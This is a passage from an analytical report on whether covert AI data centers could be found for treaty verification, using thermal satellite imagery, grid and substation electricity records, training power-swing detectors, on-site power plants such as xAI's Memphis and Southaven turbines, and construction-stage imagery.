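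The company also called the activity "near-real-time", but if a SatVu satellite took the picture, the picture was about two years old when it came out. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* records that the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, and HotSat-2 hadn't yet launched when the picture came out.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises a service that tells investors when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before its owner announces it. That seems plausible if the investor already has the site's address. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports a similar success at a Cuban oil refinery, which HotSat-2 photographed on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products. In both cases, the satellite detects when activity starts at a location the customer has supplied.

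### Sun, cloud and other warm buildings

Midday is a bad time to look for waste heat because a dark roof in full sun can be hotter than the air coming out of the cooling units, making the equipment look cool against it. After dark, the roof loses its heat to the sky, while running equipment stays warm. Geologists use night images for much the same reason. USGS's *Latest in Landsat September 2026* (2026) mentions that scientists at Yellowstone study its hot ground with thermal images taken at night. HotSat-2 crosses the equator northbound at noon, according to WMO's *Satellite* record, so its southbound passes come around midnight and should produce the more useful images.

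Cloud blocks thermal infrared day and night. Marinoni and colleagues had to average their readings over days and months, partly because of cloud. SatVu advertises monitoring "regardless of weather" on its sales page, which can't be right for a site under thick cloud. Radar works through cloud but doesn't measure heat. If clouds hide a site half the time, Landsat's usable images would be about 16 days apart instead of eight, and the gap would be much longer in some places.

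Many other buildings are warm at night. Apart from the Cuban refinery, HotSat-2's first images included a natural gas plant in Australia and the world's largest oil refinery, in India. In a photograph, pipes and tanks distinguish a refinery from a data center, but a thermal sensor with 30- or 100-meter pixels can't resolve them. Cold stores, smelters, bakeries and ordinary data centers could all cause false alarms.

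I expect steady temperature to be a poor way to tell a data center from other buildings, even though AI chips often run day and night.

The equipment stays roughly a fixed number of degrees above the outside air, so its temperature rises and falls with the weather. Cooling machines also switch on and off. *The Urban Observatory* (2019) describes an infrared camera aimed at a city skyline that could detect the cycles of individual building vents. Refineries, gas plants and cold stores also run around the clock.

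A better version of the test would check whether the equipment stays warmer than the surrounding air at 3 a.m. and on Sundays. That could rule out an office or a single-shift factory, but not any other industry that runs continuously. It would also require many cloudless images taken at different hours.

### Spreading the heat or sending it elsewhere

Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because computing heat is difficult to mask. They are right that the heat has to come out somewhere, even at a buried site. But they acknowledge that a state could weaken the signal by sending heat into a large body of water or by disguising the site as another energy-intensive plant. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more pessimistic about finding secret data centers by any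 method and would rather track the chips.

Spreading the heat out weakens its infrared signal but takes more space. If the exhaust were only 2 degrees warmer than the outside air, the site would have to move five times as much air, through about five times the area of fans, which would be easier to spot in a photograph. Shedding the heat without fans would take far more space. At the 10 to 15 watts per square meter per degree that Masley uses, a passive surface 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings would have to cover 0.7 to 1 square kilometer to shed 100 MW, which is large enough to show up even in Landsat images.

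Splitting the computers among several sites reduces the heat at each one but not the total. Scher and Thiergart expect that better methods of training across sites will let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips work together, which is one reason they prefer to track chips. A searcher would then have to find more sites, each with a weaker signal.

A river hides waste heat quite well. The discharge from a 100 MW site would warm a river carrying 100 cubic meters a second by about a quarter of a degree once it had mixed in. Close to the outfall, the water would be up to 5 degrees warmer, and a high-resolution thermal camera might detect the plume. The plume would be hard to detect with Landsat unless the river was several hundred meters wide, because Landsat's pixels would otherwise include the banks.

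Teague and colleagues cite a study in which satellites tracked the warm water from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 kilometers. That plant releases roughly 120 times as much heat as a 100 MW data center, from a single point at the sea surface, so the result is a poor guide to how well satellites could track smaller discharges. On a river, the intake and pumping station might reveal the site sooner than the warm water would, although they would look much like those of a paper mill or a waterworks.

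District heating can put the waste heat to use by piping hot water to homes and offices. *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (2025), a study of the computing behind a particle physics experiment, reports that heat exchangers can recapture 80 percent of the heat from computers, but that this is practical only near a reasonably large population. A 100 MW site would still have to get rid of about 20 MW itself. The other 80 MW would supply about 47,000 homes if each used 15,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year.

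A secret site would therefore be heating a small city, and the heating company would know where its hot water came from. Demand for heat also falls sharply in summer, while the computers produce as much as they do in winter. Unless the site shut down for the summer, it would need enough cooling equipment to handle nearly the full load, and that equipment would be visible all year. Buried heating pipes can also show up as warm lines in thermal images, though a city with district heating already has many such lines.

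Putting a data center beside a larger heat source is probably the most effective of these options against a thermal camera. A nuclear plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity gives off about 2,000 MW of waste heat, so a data center giving off 100 MW would add only 5 percent. A developer could also have innocent reasons to choose such a site. *Planning Waste-to-Energy-Coupled AI Data Centers* proposes using heat from waste incinerators to run data centers' cooling, which would save electricity but wouldn't reduce the heat that the data centers have to release.

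The neighbor's heat doesn't hide the building, its power supply or its fans from an ordinary photograph, and a camera with 3.5-meter pixels could still separate the data center's equipment from the neighbor's. The heat also provides cover only while the neighbor is running. When a refinery or power plant shuts down for weeks of maintenance, the data center would be the warm part of the site.

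## Can the electricity draw be lost in the national grid?

A data center drawing 200 MW would be too small to show up in China's national electricity statistics, but the engineers who run the substation supplying it would almost certainly notice it. Finding a covert site by its electricity use therefore depends mostly on getting local records, which the state hiding the site usually controls.

### In the national total

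Published estimates of the power draw of 100,000 H100e go up to 200 MW. A site drawing that much all year would use 1.75 terawatt-hours (TWh) (200 MW × 8,760 hours). China used 10,368 TWh in 2025, according to EHangzhou's *China's total power use exceeds 10 trillion kWh in 2025* (2026). The United States used 3,900 TWh in 2023, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). A reasonable stand-in for a mid-sized country is 90 TWh a year. Finland, Belgium and Chile each use less than that, according to Engadget's *The Biden administration now requires large cryptocurrency miners to report*.

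| Yearly electricity use | Share taken by 10 MW | Share taken by 200 MW | Share taken by 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 10,368 TWh | 0.0008% | 0.017% | 0.084% |
| United States, 3,900 TWh | 0.002% | 0.045% | 0.22% |
| A country using 90 TWh | 0.1% | 1.9% | 9.7% |

Real sites average less than their maximum power, so their shares would be somewhat smaller.

Rounding alone could hide a 200 MW data center in China's national electricity total. Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) gives the total as 10,400 TWh, while the more exact figure is 10,368.2 TWh. The difference is about 32 TWh, enough to run 18 such sites for a year. Xinhua also reports that consumption grew by 5 percent in 2025, which is about 490 TWh, or the annual use of 280 such sites.

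Even a very large project would barely change China's total electricity use. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that an American crash program could gather the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. Running them would take 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW. A project drawing that much power all year would use 65 TWh, or 0.6 percent of China's annual consumption.

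Wasil and colleagues note that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to argue that the government exaggerated the growth. This method might detect an exaggeration of one or two percentage points, but a 200 MW site would add less than 0.02% to China's total electricity use. A government hiding such a site could also leave it out of the statistics, which it compiles itself.

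In the 90 TWh country, a 1,000 MW site would use nearly a tenth of all electricity, too much for statisticians to overlook. A 200 MW site would add about 2 percent to national demand, and analysts abroad might attribute that increase to a cold winter or a new steelworks.

### At the substation

Local records are more useful because they show when customers use electricity as well as how much. Most customers use less at night, but a busy data center draws nearly as much at 3 a.m. as at noon, a pattern engineers call a flat load.

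Suppose a substation supplies a town that uses 30 MW in the afternoon and 15 MW at night. A new data center drawing a constant 10 MW would raise the afternoon load by a third and the night load by two-thirds, so it would be easier to detect in the overnight minimum. The utility could also compare the power leaving the substation with the amounts on its customers' bills. Wires and transformers lose only a few percent of the electricity, which wouldn't explain an unbilled 10 MW out of 40.

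Koopmanschap and Barten list many other customers that draw power at a steady rate, including aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and buildings with a lot of refrigeration. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. They conclude that a utility would notice a 10 MW load but couldn't tell from its size that the customer was running AI.

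Responses to price spikes might help distinguish some of these customers. EIA reports that cryptocurrency miners cut their use when electricity gets expensive in places where prices fluctuate, and that one Texas program had signed up large customers, many of them miners, to cut as much as 1,530 MW at peak demand. The owner of a covert AI site would have less reason to stop, because it has far more expensive chips and a deadline. A load that stays flat when prices jump is probably not a bitcoin mine, though it could still be a chip factory.

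Regional totals can show the industry's growth without revealing any particular site. In Oregon, data centers went from about 3 percent of electricity use to about 23 percent in a decade and accounted for 96 percent of the growth in sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). One more data center would attract little attention there, but it would stand out in a region where demand had been flat for years. The size of the grid also matters. Pennsylvania has about 48 GW of generating capacity by Berg and Ho's estimate, so a 200 MW site would need only about 0.4 percent of it.

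### Bitcoin mines that nobody had listed

The best real test of this kind of search began when members of Congress asked how much electricity American cryptocurrency mines used. Nobody had a list of the mines. By early 2024, EIA had found 137 of them. It knew the maximum power of 101, which totaled 10,275 MW, or about 100 MW each. (Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the 10,275 MW to all 137.) It knew both the location and the maximum power of only 52, in 21 states.

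EIA found the mines through trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches, and miners' replies to letters from Congress. It explained that mines were hard to pick out among millions of electricity customers and that miners often moved in search of cheaper power, sometimes with their machines in shipping containers. The average mine in the count used ten times as much power as a site with 10,000 H100e would, and its owner usually had no reason to hide it.

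Electricity data helped once the press had identified a site. EIA records showed output at five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania rising sharply from 2021, when cryptocurrency miners moved in. The agency was already collecting those figures, but it relied on press articles and company reports to connect them with mining.

EIA's two estimates of the industry's electricity use also show how imprecise such numbers are. EIA estimated 25 to 91 TWh a year from a global index of bitcoin mining, and about 70 TWh from the list, assuming the mines ran at 80 percent of capacity. The first range spans 66 TWh, enough to hide the annual use of 37 data centers that each draw a constant 200 MW.

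The agency planned to settle the matter with a compulsory monthly survey, then discontinued it. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still reprinted the map of 52 sites, with a warning that it was incomplete.

China is a harder case because the miners there were hiding. The government banned all cryptocurrency transactions in 2021. The Congressional Research Service says that some miners reportedly kept operating illegally, and it cites an index in which China still had 21 percent of bitcoin mining that December. If bitcoin used 120 TWh a year worldwide, EIA's middle figure for 2023, that share would be about 25 TWh, roughly as much as 14 large AI data centers use. The government apparently failed to shut this mining down despite having legal authority over every utility in the country, though the miners were probably spread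 over many small sites and some local officials may have tolerated them.

### Why training makes the power swing

The power draw of AI training rises and falls with each training step, a pattern that smelters and mines mostly lack. In each step, the accelerators all calculate and then exchange their results, which takes less power than calculating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a published model in which each step lasts about a second, calculating takes up 55 to 80 percent of it, and power falls by roughly 30 percent during the exchange. The draw of a 100 MW training run would therefore drop by about 30 MW and recover every second or so.

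The swing is large because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. With 10,000 chips in step, the total swings 10,000 times as much as one chip's draw. If the chips fluctuated independently, most of the fluctuations would cancel, and the total would vary only about 100 times as much as one chip's draw. Serving a finished model to the public is closer to the independent case, since requests arrive and finish at irregular times.

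Kimpson and colleagues simulate only a meter on the data center's own supply. A sensor elsewhere on the grid could plausibly pick up the swing if it were near the site, because 30 MW is a big change at a substation carrying a few hundred. Detecting the swing across a whole country looks nearly hopeless. China's average demand is about 1.18 million MW, so the swing would be about one part in 40,000, mixed in with the fluctuations of every other customer.

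Billing meters add up electricity over many minutes, so the usual records wouldn't show rapid swings in a data center's power draw. Grid operators have faster instruments, called phasor measurement units, that report tens of times a second, but those belong to the host country. Grid operators also want to get rid of the swings because they strain the grid, and a data center might install smoothing equipment for that reason alone.

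### Hidden work behind a declared meter

A state could avoid adding a suspicious new load to the grid by running forbidden work inside a declared data center, where heavy electricity use is expected. Inspectors could then clamp their own meter onto the incoming cable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote two papers on what inspectors could learn from such a meter. The first, from October 2026, covers whether the chips are training a model, and the second, from November, covers how much undeclared computing they could be doing.

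The October paper's detector takes five minutes of readings, cuts them into overlapping 16-second pieces, and measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Training makes one frequency stand out, but that frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links get congested. The detector therefore uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the strongest signal whose frequency changes only slowly from one piece to the next. It raises an alarm if the result scores higher than 99 percent of simulated recordings in which the main job is serving a model.

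In tests on 200 simulated recordings of each kind, the Viterbi detector caught at least 96 percent of the training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent when the rhythm wandered by a typical 0.4 cycles a second. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the Viterbi detector caught only a third of the runs.

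A 1 percent false-alarm rate is too high for continuous use. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a data center whose operator is hiding nothing would set off about three false alarms a day. To fix this, Kimpson and colleagues combined all of a day's results into one test, which gave 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

Only one of eight general ways of disguising the rhythm badly weakened the detector. Operators who used it needed roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model, and the day-long test still caught at least 87 percent of them.

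These are good results, but nobody has yet repeated them on a real data center. The researchers had no recordings from one and built their own model of ordinary serving work. The detector also responds to rhythm, whatever the cause, so large batches of routine AI work could set it off, and so could a small training run that the agreement permits.

The November paper has more discouraging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the fact that every operation on a chip costs energy, so the total on the meter limits how many operations the chip performed. But the cost of an operation varies with the number format, the data, the chip's voltage and the distance the data travel. The inspectors know what work the operator declared, but they don't know exactly how much energy it needed. Hidden work can fit inside that uncertainty:

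Hidden work ≤ (uncertainty in cost per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest cost per hidden operation

The researchers measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips, a generation older than the H100. A declared operation in 16-bit arithmetic used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the hidden operation that needed the least energy used about 0.51 picojoules. The chip's overhead was between 60 and 101 watts. Hidden work is also limited to the time that declared work leaves free.

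Inspectors face the worst case when the declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about the resources that work requires then leaves room for hidden work worth 0.90 of the chip's declared capacity, and the overhead adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The total can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This is an upper bound that real schedules may not reach, but an experiment showed that the true maximum is at least 0.41.

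Inspectors could lower the ceiling to 0.071 if they reran the declared work on their own chips, knew the clock speed of the operator's chips, and could assume that the hidden work was of a realistic kind. A tighter assumption about overhead would lower it to 0.059. But no method of checking the clock speed is ready for use, and without one, rerunning the work leaves the ceiling at about 1.

If the A100 results carried over to a site with 100,000 H100e declared under a treaty, a fraction of 0.41 would mean 41,000 H100e of hidden capacity, four times the largest cluster that *A Narrow Path* would allow. Even 0.059 would mean 5,900 H100e. The results may not carry over, since Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips using the chips' own energy counters. A meter at the fence would also include cooling and conversion losses, adding to the uncertainty. If undeclared chips were smuggled into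 the building, free time on the declared chips would no longer limit the hidden work, though the smuggled chips would use some power even when idle.

Under the formula, the limit falls to zero when the declared work keeps the chips fully busy, because no free time is left. The 0.41 result came from a chip whose declared work used only 22 percent of its capacity. As a practical safeguard, an inspector could reasonably ask why a company had left expensive accelerators idle for most of the day, and ask it to switch some of them off.

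### Who can read the records

Both papers assume inspectors have a trusted meter at a known site. An undeclared site has no such meter, so anyone searching for it needs the utility's records.

The utility knows how much electricity a data center uses, since it bills the customer and has to plan for the load. A national government may know less. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), no source comprehensively measures energy use at American data centers. In March, EIA (2026) began voluntary trial surveys of 196 companies in three areas. On November 27 it proposed a yearly national survey of every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. It expects about 1,400 responses and would publish only combined figures. The notice doesn't specify whether answering will be compulsory.

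Another American measure would identify individual customers. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that federal regulators have approved a proposal requiring utilities to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. A treaty inspectorate with access to such a register could compare it with the list of declared sites in a day. However, 50 MW is enough for about 50,000 H100e, so a site nearly five times the limit in *A Narrow Path* could avoid registration.

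Researchers disagree about whether outsiders could use electricity data without permission. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among national technical means, because a foreign intelligence service could steal grid data or place its own measuring devices. Koopmanschap and Barten say that energy monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state would refuse. Theft avoids the need for cooperation, but it makes energy monitoring much less dependable than satellite imagery. Satellites pass over every province, while espionage may yield the records of one region and nothing from the next. Outsiders also can't easily tell which utilities a rival has broken into.

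A state could also falsify the records. Bills would be easier to fake than control-room readings, because the grid's operators need accurate readings to prevent blackouts. A service that obtained the control-room data would have fairly good evidence of a large load and its location, but not of how the customer used the power. Wasil and colleagues propose estimating computing capacity from energy use, but admit that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. 10 MW of IT power could support from 8,000 to 23,000 H100e, based on the efficiencies Epoch AI estimates for Google's Omaha site now and in 2028.

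Stolen customer records would be most useful alongside overhead photographs. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site built to look like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power. A searcher with the records for one province could pick out the constant loads above 10 MW and look at each address from above. Smelters and paper mills would be recognizable, and their industrial use would account for the load. A warehouse drawing 10 MW at three in the morning would be a good candidate for a challenge inspection. This method would work only if the data center bought its electricity from the grid.

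## Does an on-site power plant make a site harder to find?

A covert site that generated its own electricity would stay out of the utility's records, but most power plants are easier to find than a data center. A state would hide the data center better by putting it next to a power station that other governments already know about.

A site off the grid also doesn't need a long high-voltage line. Scher and colleagues point out that public satellite images show the lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. On-site power is also now too common to arouse suspicion by itself. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, cite a count of 189 GW of gas-fired capacity in development to power American data centers directly, nearly twice as much as six months earlier. Developers are choosing on-site power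 partly because a grid connection can take years.

A site with its own power plant still needs fuel, and the fuel supply usually leaves records too. Gas companies meter their customers much as electricity companies do, so a spy service would need to break into the gas company instead.

Epoch AI finds that data centers that start on their own power almost always connect to the grid eventually, so a substation appears anyway. A site that never connected would need spare generators to cover breakdowns. It would also have to absorb the second-by-second power swings of AI training, which a large grid spreads across many power stations.

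### What 100 MW takes

A constant 100 MW adds up to 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. The figures below assume typical efficiencies and are only rough.

| Source | Fuel or water for 100 MW | Land | Heat from the plant | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 650,000 m³ of gas a day | A few hectares | 186 MW | Stacks, hot exhaust, pipeline, nitrogen dioxide |
| Diesel engines | 600,000 liters a day | A few hectares | 150 MW | Tanker trucks, hot exhaust, nitrogen dioxide |
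| Hydropower | 113 m³ of water a second, falling 100 m | Often a large reservoir | Almost none | Dam, reservoir, water pipes |
| Nuclear reactor | About 2 tons of fuel a year | Tens of hectares | 200 MW | Reactor building, cooling towers or warm water |
| Solar with batteries | None | About 600 hectares | Almost none | Panels, hundreds of battery containers |

A simple gas turbine turns about 35 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity. A day's output at 100 MW is 8.64 trillion joules, and a cubic meter of natural gas holds about 38 million joules:

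8.64 trillion ÷ 0.35 ÷ 38 million ≈ 650,000 cubic meters of gas a day

The plant would need a pipeline, since delivering that much gas by road as a liquid would take about 27 tanker trucks a day. The fuel energy that isn't turned into electricity becomes heat, mostly in exhaust at around 500°C. With the data center's own 100 MW included, the site would give off nearly three times as much heat as it would on grid power, and the stacks would be far hotter than any chiller. A combined-cycle plant, which uses the exhaust to drive a steam turbine, needs about a third less gas but is bigger and takes longer to build. According to the Federation of American Scientists, gas turbines in photographs usually stand in rows facing the same way, and their exhaust stacks look like circles.

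Data centers already keep diesel engines for emergencies, so the engines wouldn't look suspicious. Running them all the time would take about 20 tanker trucks of fuel a day. It would also pollute heavily, since large diesels without exhaust treatment emit about 6 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per MWh. Epoch AI suspects that air pollution rules are why American data centers mostly keep diesel for backup, because a gigawatt of generators could exceed the 100-ton annual threshold for major permits within hours. A government could exempt a secret site from the rules, but the pollution would still be visible.

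A hydropower plant produces no exhaust and needs no fuel deliveries, and the river can carry away the data center's heat. A plant where the water falls 500 meters instead of 100 could supply the same power with a fifth of the flow. But a new dam is very conspicuous, so a covert site would probably have to use an existing one.

A reactor's fuel deliveries would be easy to miss, since a truck or two could bring a year's supply, but the reactor itself would be a much bigger secret to keep than the data center. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their reactors to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts the uranium or plutonium. These checks, called safeguards, don't cover who uses the electricity. In the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States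 and China, the IAEA inspects only facilities the government offers for inspection.

Solar power needs the most land by far. In a sunny desert, a square meter of panel produces about 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) a day, averaged over the year:

2,400,000 kWh ÷ 1 kWh per square meter = 2.4 square kilometers of panels

Rows of panels need gaps so that they don't shade each other, and if the panels cover 40 percent of the ground, the farm takes up 6 square kilometers. OpenAI's whole Stargate campus in Abilene, which its developer plans to expand to 1.2 GW, covers 3.5 square kilometers according to Epoch AI. If winter output fell by a third, the solar farm would have to grow to 9 square kilometers or the computers would have to slow down. Sixteen hours of storage would take about 400 battery containers holding 4 MWh each. Even free satellite images would show a farm this size. Solar farms are common,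 but a searcher might wonder why one had hundreds of battery containers and no power line leading away.

### Counting turbines in Memphis

xAI's first data center in Memphis, Colossus 1, shows how accurately outsiders can count generators once they have an address. Residents noticed gas turbines there in the summer of 2024. That August, the county health department found no permits for the site when campaigners asked, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the legal group that investigated the turbines. xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15.

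The group then arranged a flight over the site. An aerial photograph from March 31, 2025, showed 35 turbines. After the mayor claimed that only 15 were running, a second flight in April took thermal images, which showed more than 30 in operation. The NAACP's *Elon Musk’s xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025), a statement by the civil rights organization, describes nearly all of them as giving off significant heat. The number with permits at the time was zero. (The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 in 2024, which doesn't fit the county's reply or xAI's later application.)

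In June the NAACP gave notice that it would sue, and the Southern Environmental Law Center says xAI then removed all the unpermitted turbines. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* says turbines were being removed because a new substation was supplying 150 MW from the grid. About half the operating turbines were to stay until a second substation opened. Both explanations could be partly true. The county approved 15 turbines in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

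Conditions in Memphis were nearly ideal for counting turbines. They stood outdoors at a known address, and a small plane could legally fly over them, which a rival government's aircraft couldn't do over a closed site. The Federation of American Scientists says satellite photographs could also have counted the turbines, but an ordinary photograph wouldn't have settled the dispute over how many were running. A thermal satellite with 3.5-meter pixels might have settled it on a clear night.

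### The plume over Southaven

xAI put the gas power plant for Colossus 2, its second Memphis data center, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, according to Scientific American. The first turbines arrived in August 2025. The public learned in November that they were running, when neighbors complained about the noise. Thermal drone footage in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* later showed them running. By August 2026 the site had 69 turbines, with a total capacity of about 1,770 MW.

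Satellites could also detect the exhaust. Burning gas at high temperatures produces nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which absorbs sunlight in a pattern that instruments in orbit can measure. An American instrument called TEMPO scans North America every daylight hour, with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 kilometers. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) found that average nitrogen dioxide within 10 kilometers of the plant was 50 percent higher in April to July 2026 than a year earlier. They could detect the plume in data from as early as December 2025, a month after the neighbors complained.

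Qiang and colleagues also tested whether the plant would stand out to someone who didn't know where to look. They compared Southaven with 655 other American urban locations, and its increase was the most unusual. They then searched the contiguous United States for lasting increases, without giving the software the locations of any pollution sources. For August and September 2026, Southaven ranked first among 227,072 grid cells. In some versions of the spring search, it ranked second, behind a Colorado wildfire.

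This is much better evidence that an unknown site could be found than anything published on thermal cameras. Still, the researchers had chosen Southaven before they ran the search, and they detected a power plant, whose exhaust would be the same whether it powered an AI data center or a town. The search also relied on comparing 2026 with earlier years, so a plant that had been running for years wouldn't have stood out in the same way.

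It was also an unusually dirty plant. Only 14 of the 69 turbines had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to remove most of the nitrogen oxides. Qiang and colleagues estimate that turbines without SCR emitted about 0.46 kilograms per MWh and those with it about 0.04. They put the detection limit at this site at about 100 kilograms an hour. Dividing the limit by those rates gives the smallest plant the method could detect:

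- without SCR, 100 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 217 MW;
- with SCR, 100 ÷ 0.04 = 2,500 MW.

Even without SCR, a 100 MW plant would emit only about 46 kilograms an hour, too little for this method to detect. Gauld and colleagues conclude that they couldn't have detected Southaven if it had emitted only 47 kilograms an hour. They calculate that rate from the permit for its 41 permanent turbines, all of which must have SCR. Modern power plants normally have good pollution controls, so a clean exhaust wouldn't be suspicious.

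The 217 MW figure is only a rough guide, because the two teams disagree about how much the plant emitted. Gauld and colleagues' satellite measurements average 870 kilograms an hour after February 2026. Qiang and colleagues estimated 216 kilograms an hour for April to July, based on the number of machines, their operating hours and their expected emissions. Gas deliveries in late summer imply 181 to 309 kilograms an hour, which fits the lower estimate. The deliveries confirm how much fuel the turbines burned, but the range also depends on the assumption that they polluted as little as similar turbines did in tests. If they polluted more, the satellite estimate could be more accurate.

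Other satellites could extend the search. Southaven's increase was also the most unusual in the country in data from TROPOMI, a European instrument that covers most of the world daily. ESA's *Detecting nitrogen dioxide from power plants with Sentinel 2* reports that Sentinel-2 and Landsat, whose pixels are much smaller, can measure plumes from individual power plants. Those measurements might help trace a broad hot spot to one set of stacks.

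Pipeline records also showed the site's growth. The gas capacity under contract at its delivery point rose on May 7, 2026, the month the turbine fleet reached 1.5 GW. Lawsuits produced more records, but outsiders' counts could lag behind the actual fleet. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the NAACP's April complaint listed at least 27 turbines totaling at least 495 MW. State records later put the fleet at about 1,000 MW that month. On October 30 a federal judge let the case proceed, ruling that the turbines were not exempt from air permits as "mobile sources". A government hiding a site wouldn't publish the site's pipeline contracts or let campaigners sue.

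### Beside a power station everyone knows

If a state built the data center next to an existing power station, other governments would already know about the stacks, pipeline and plume, and the location wouldn't look strange. Federation of American Scientists images show a power station just northwest of the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, a site its owner has publicly announced.

A neighboring power plant could confuse a searcher, as the Southaven site shows. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, runs a gas-fired station about 1.5 kilometers from xAI's turbines, too close for TEMPO to separate the two reliably. The researchers ruled out the station because its hourly reports showed emissions of only about 20 kilograms an hour. Few rival governments would publish such reports about a station supplying a secret data center. If that station already ran at full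 power, diverting some of its output to the data center wouldn't create a new plume.

The diversion would still leave a gap between what the station generates and what reaches the grid. If a 1,000 MW station sent 100 MW next door, its fuel use and waste heat would match 1,000 MW while the grid received 900 MW. Detecting the difference would require accurate figures for both generation and grid supply. Satellites are unlikely to provide them. Gauld and colleagues' estimate of Southaven's emissions had a 19 percent error even after months of averaging. Stolen control-room data or fuel records would be more useful, though analysts might attribute the shortfall to old equipment. A 10 MW diversion would be even harder to notice because a large coal or nuclear station uses several percent of its output to run its own pumps and fans.

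A military reactor might send nothing to the grid, so there would be no grid figure to compare with its output. It would also have guards and restricted airspace, and in a nuclear-weapon state the IAEA would normally have no access. Few such reactors would be suitable, however, because those built for submarines or for making plutonium mostly generate far less than 100 MW of electricity, or none. Foreign analysts also watch these sites closely for signs of weapons work and could notice a reactor running more than its known purpose required, though they would probably suspect a bomb program before a data center.

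In either case, photographs could still show the data center's own chillers, which a power station has little other use for.

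## What does construction reveal?

A large data center is easiest to notice during construction, which usually takes more than a year, covers a large area and happens outdoors. But the early stages look like those of any big building, and the equipment that identifies a data center mostly arrives in the last few months.

### From bare soil to running fans

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages, from clearing the land to commissioning, when the owner tests the equipment and starts up the site. The table groups the stages by what a satellite image shows. Two of the examples come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, an entry on a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas.

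| Stage | What an image shows | How long it lasts | How specific it is to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing and layout | Bare soil, roads, outlines of buildings | Nearly 6 months at Shackelford | Hardly at all |
| Foundations | Dark membrane, then pale concrete slabs | More than 4 months at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates | Low, unless the layout of the racks is visible |
| Steel, roof and walls | A metal frame, then a wide flat roof | About 3 months from first steel to first roofing at Shackelford | Low, since a warehouse looks the same |
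| Substation, generators, cooling | Transformers, rows of boxes, fans | About 5 months from finished roof to first operation | High when all three appear together |
| Operation | Blurred fans, water vapor, parked cars | As long as the site runs | Shows activity, not its purpose |

Cleared land shows up even in free satellite images, which Epoch AI used to measure 0.39 square kilometers for Colossus 1 in Memphis and 11 square kilometers for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. Clearing usually means that a project will be built. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026), a report by the satellite monitoring company SynMax, found that developers had cleared land for projects totaling 136 GW and canceled only one of them, a solar farm. But clearing doesn't reliably show what will be built. In Lordstown, Ohio, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found cleared land but no large data center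 under construction at a site used mainly to make AI servers.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that an analyst might be able to use an image of a data hall's foundations, taken before the roof goes on, to work out how many rows of racks it will hold. It gives no worked example. The foundations are also exposed only briefly. At Shackelford, the outlines of five buildings were visible on January 18, 2026, and workers were roofing the first by April 14.

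Cooling equipment can arrive long after the building. Epoch AI judged from a February 2025 image that Building 4 at Huawei's Horinger campus was structurally complete except for several cooling towers. By March 2026 the building had more towers, but a crane still stood over it and no vapor was rising. It was running by May 12, almost 15 months after the first image. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if the cooling or power equipment is late.

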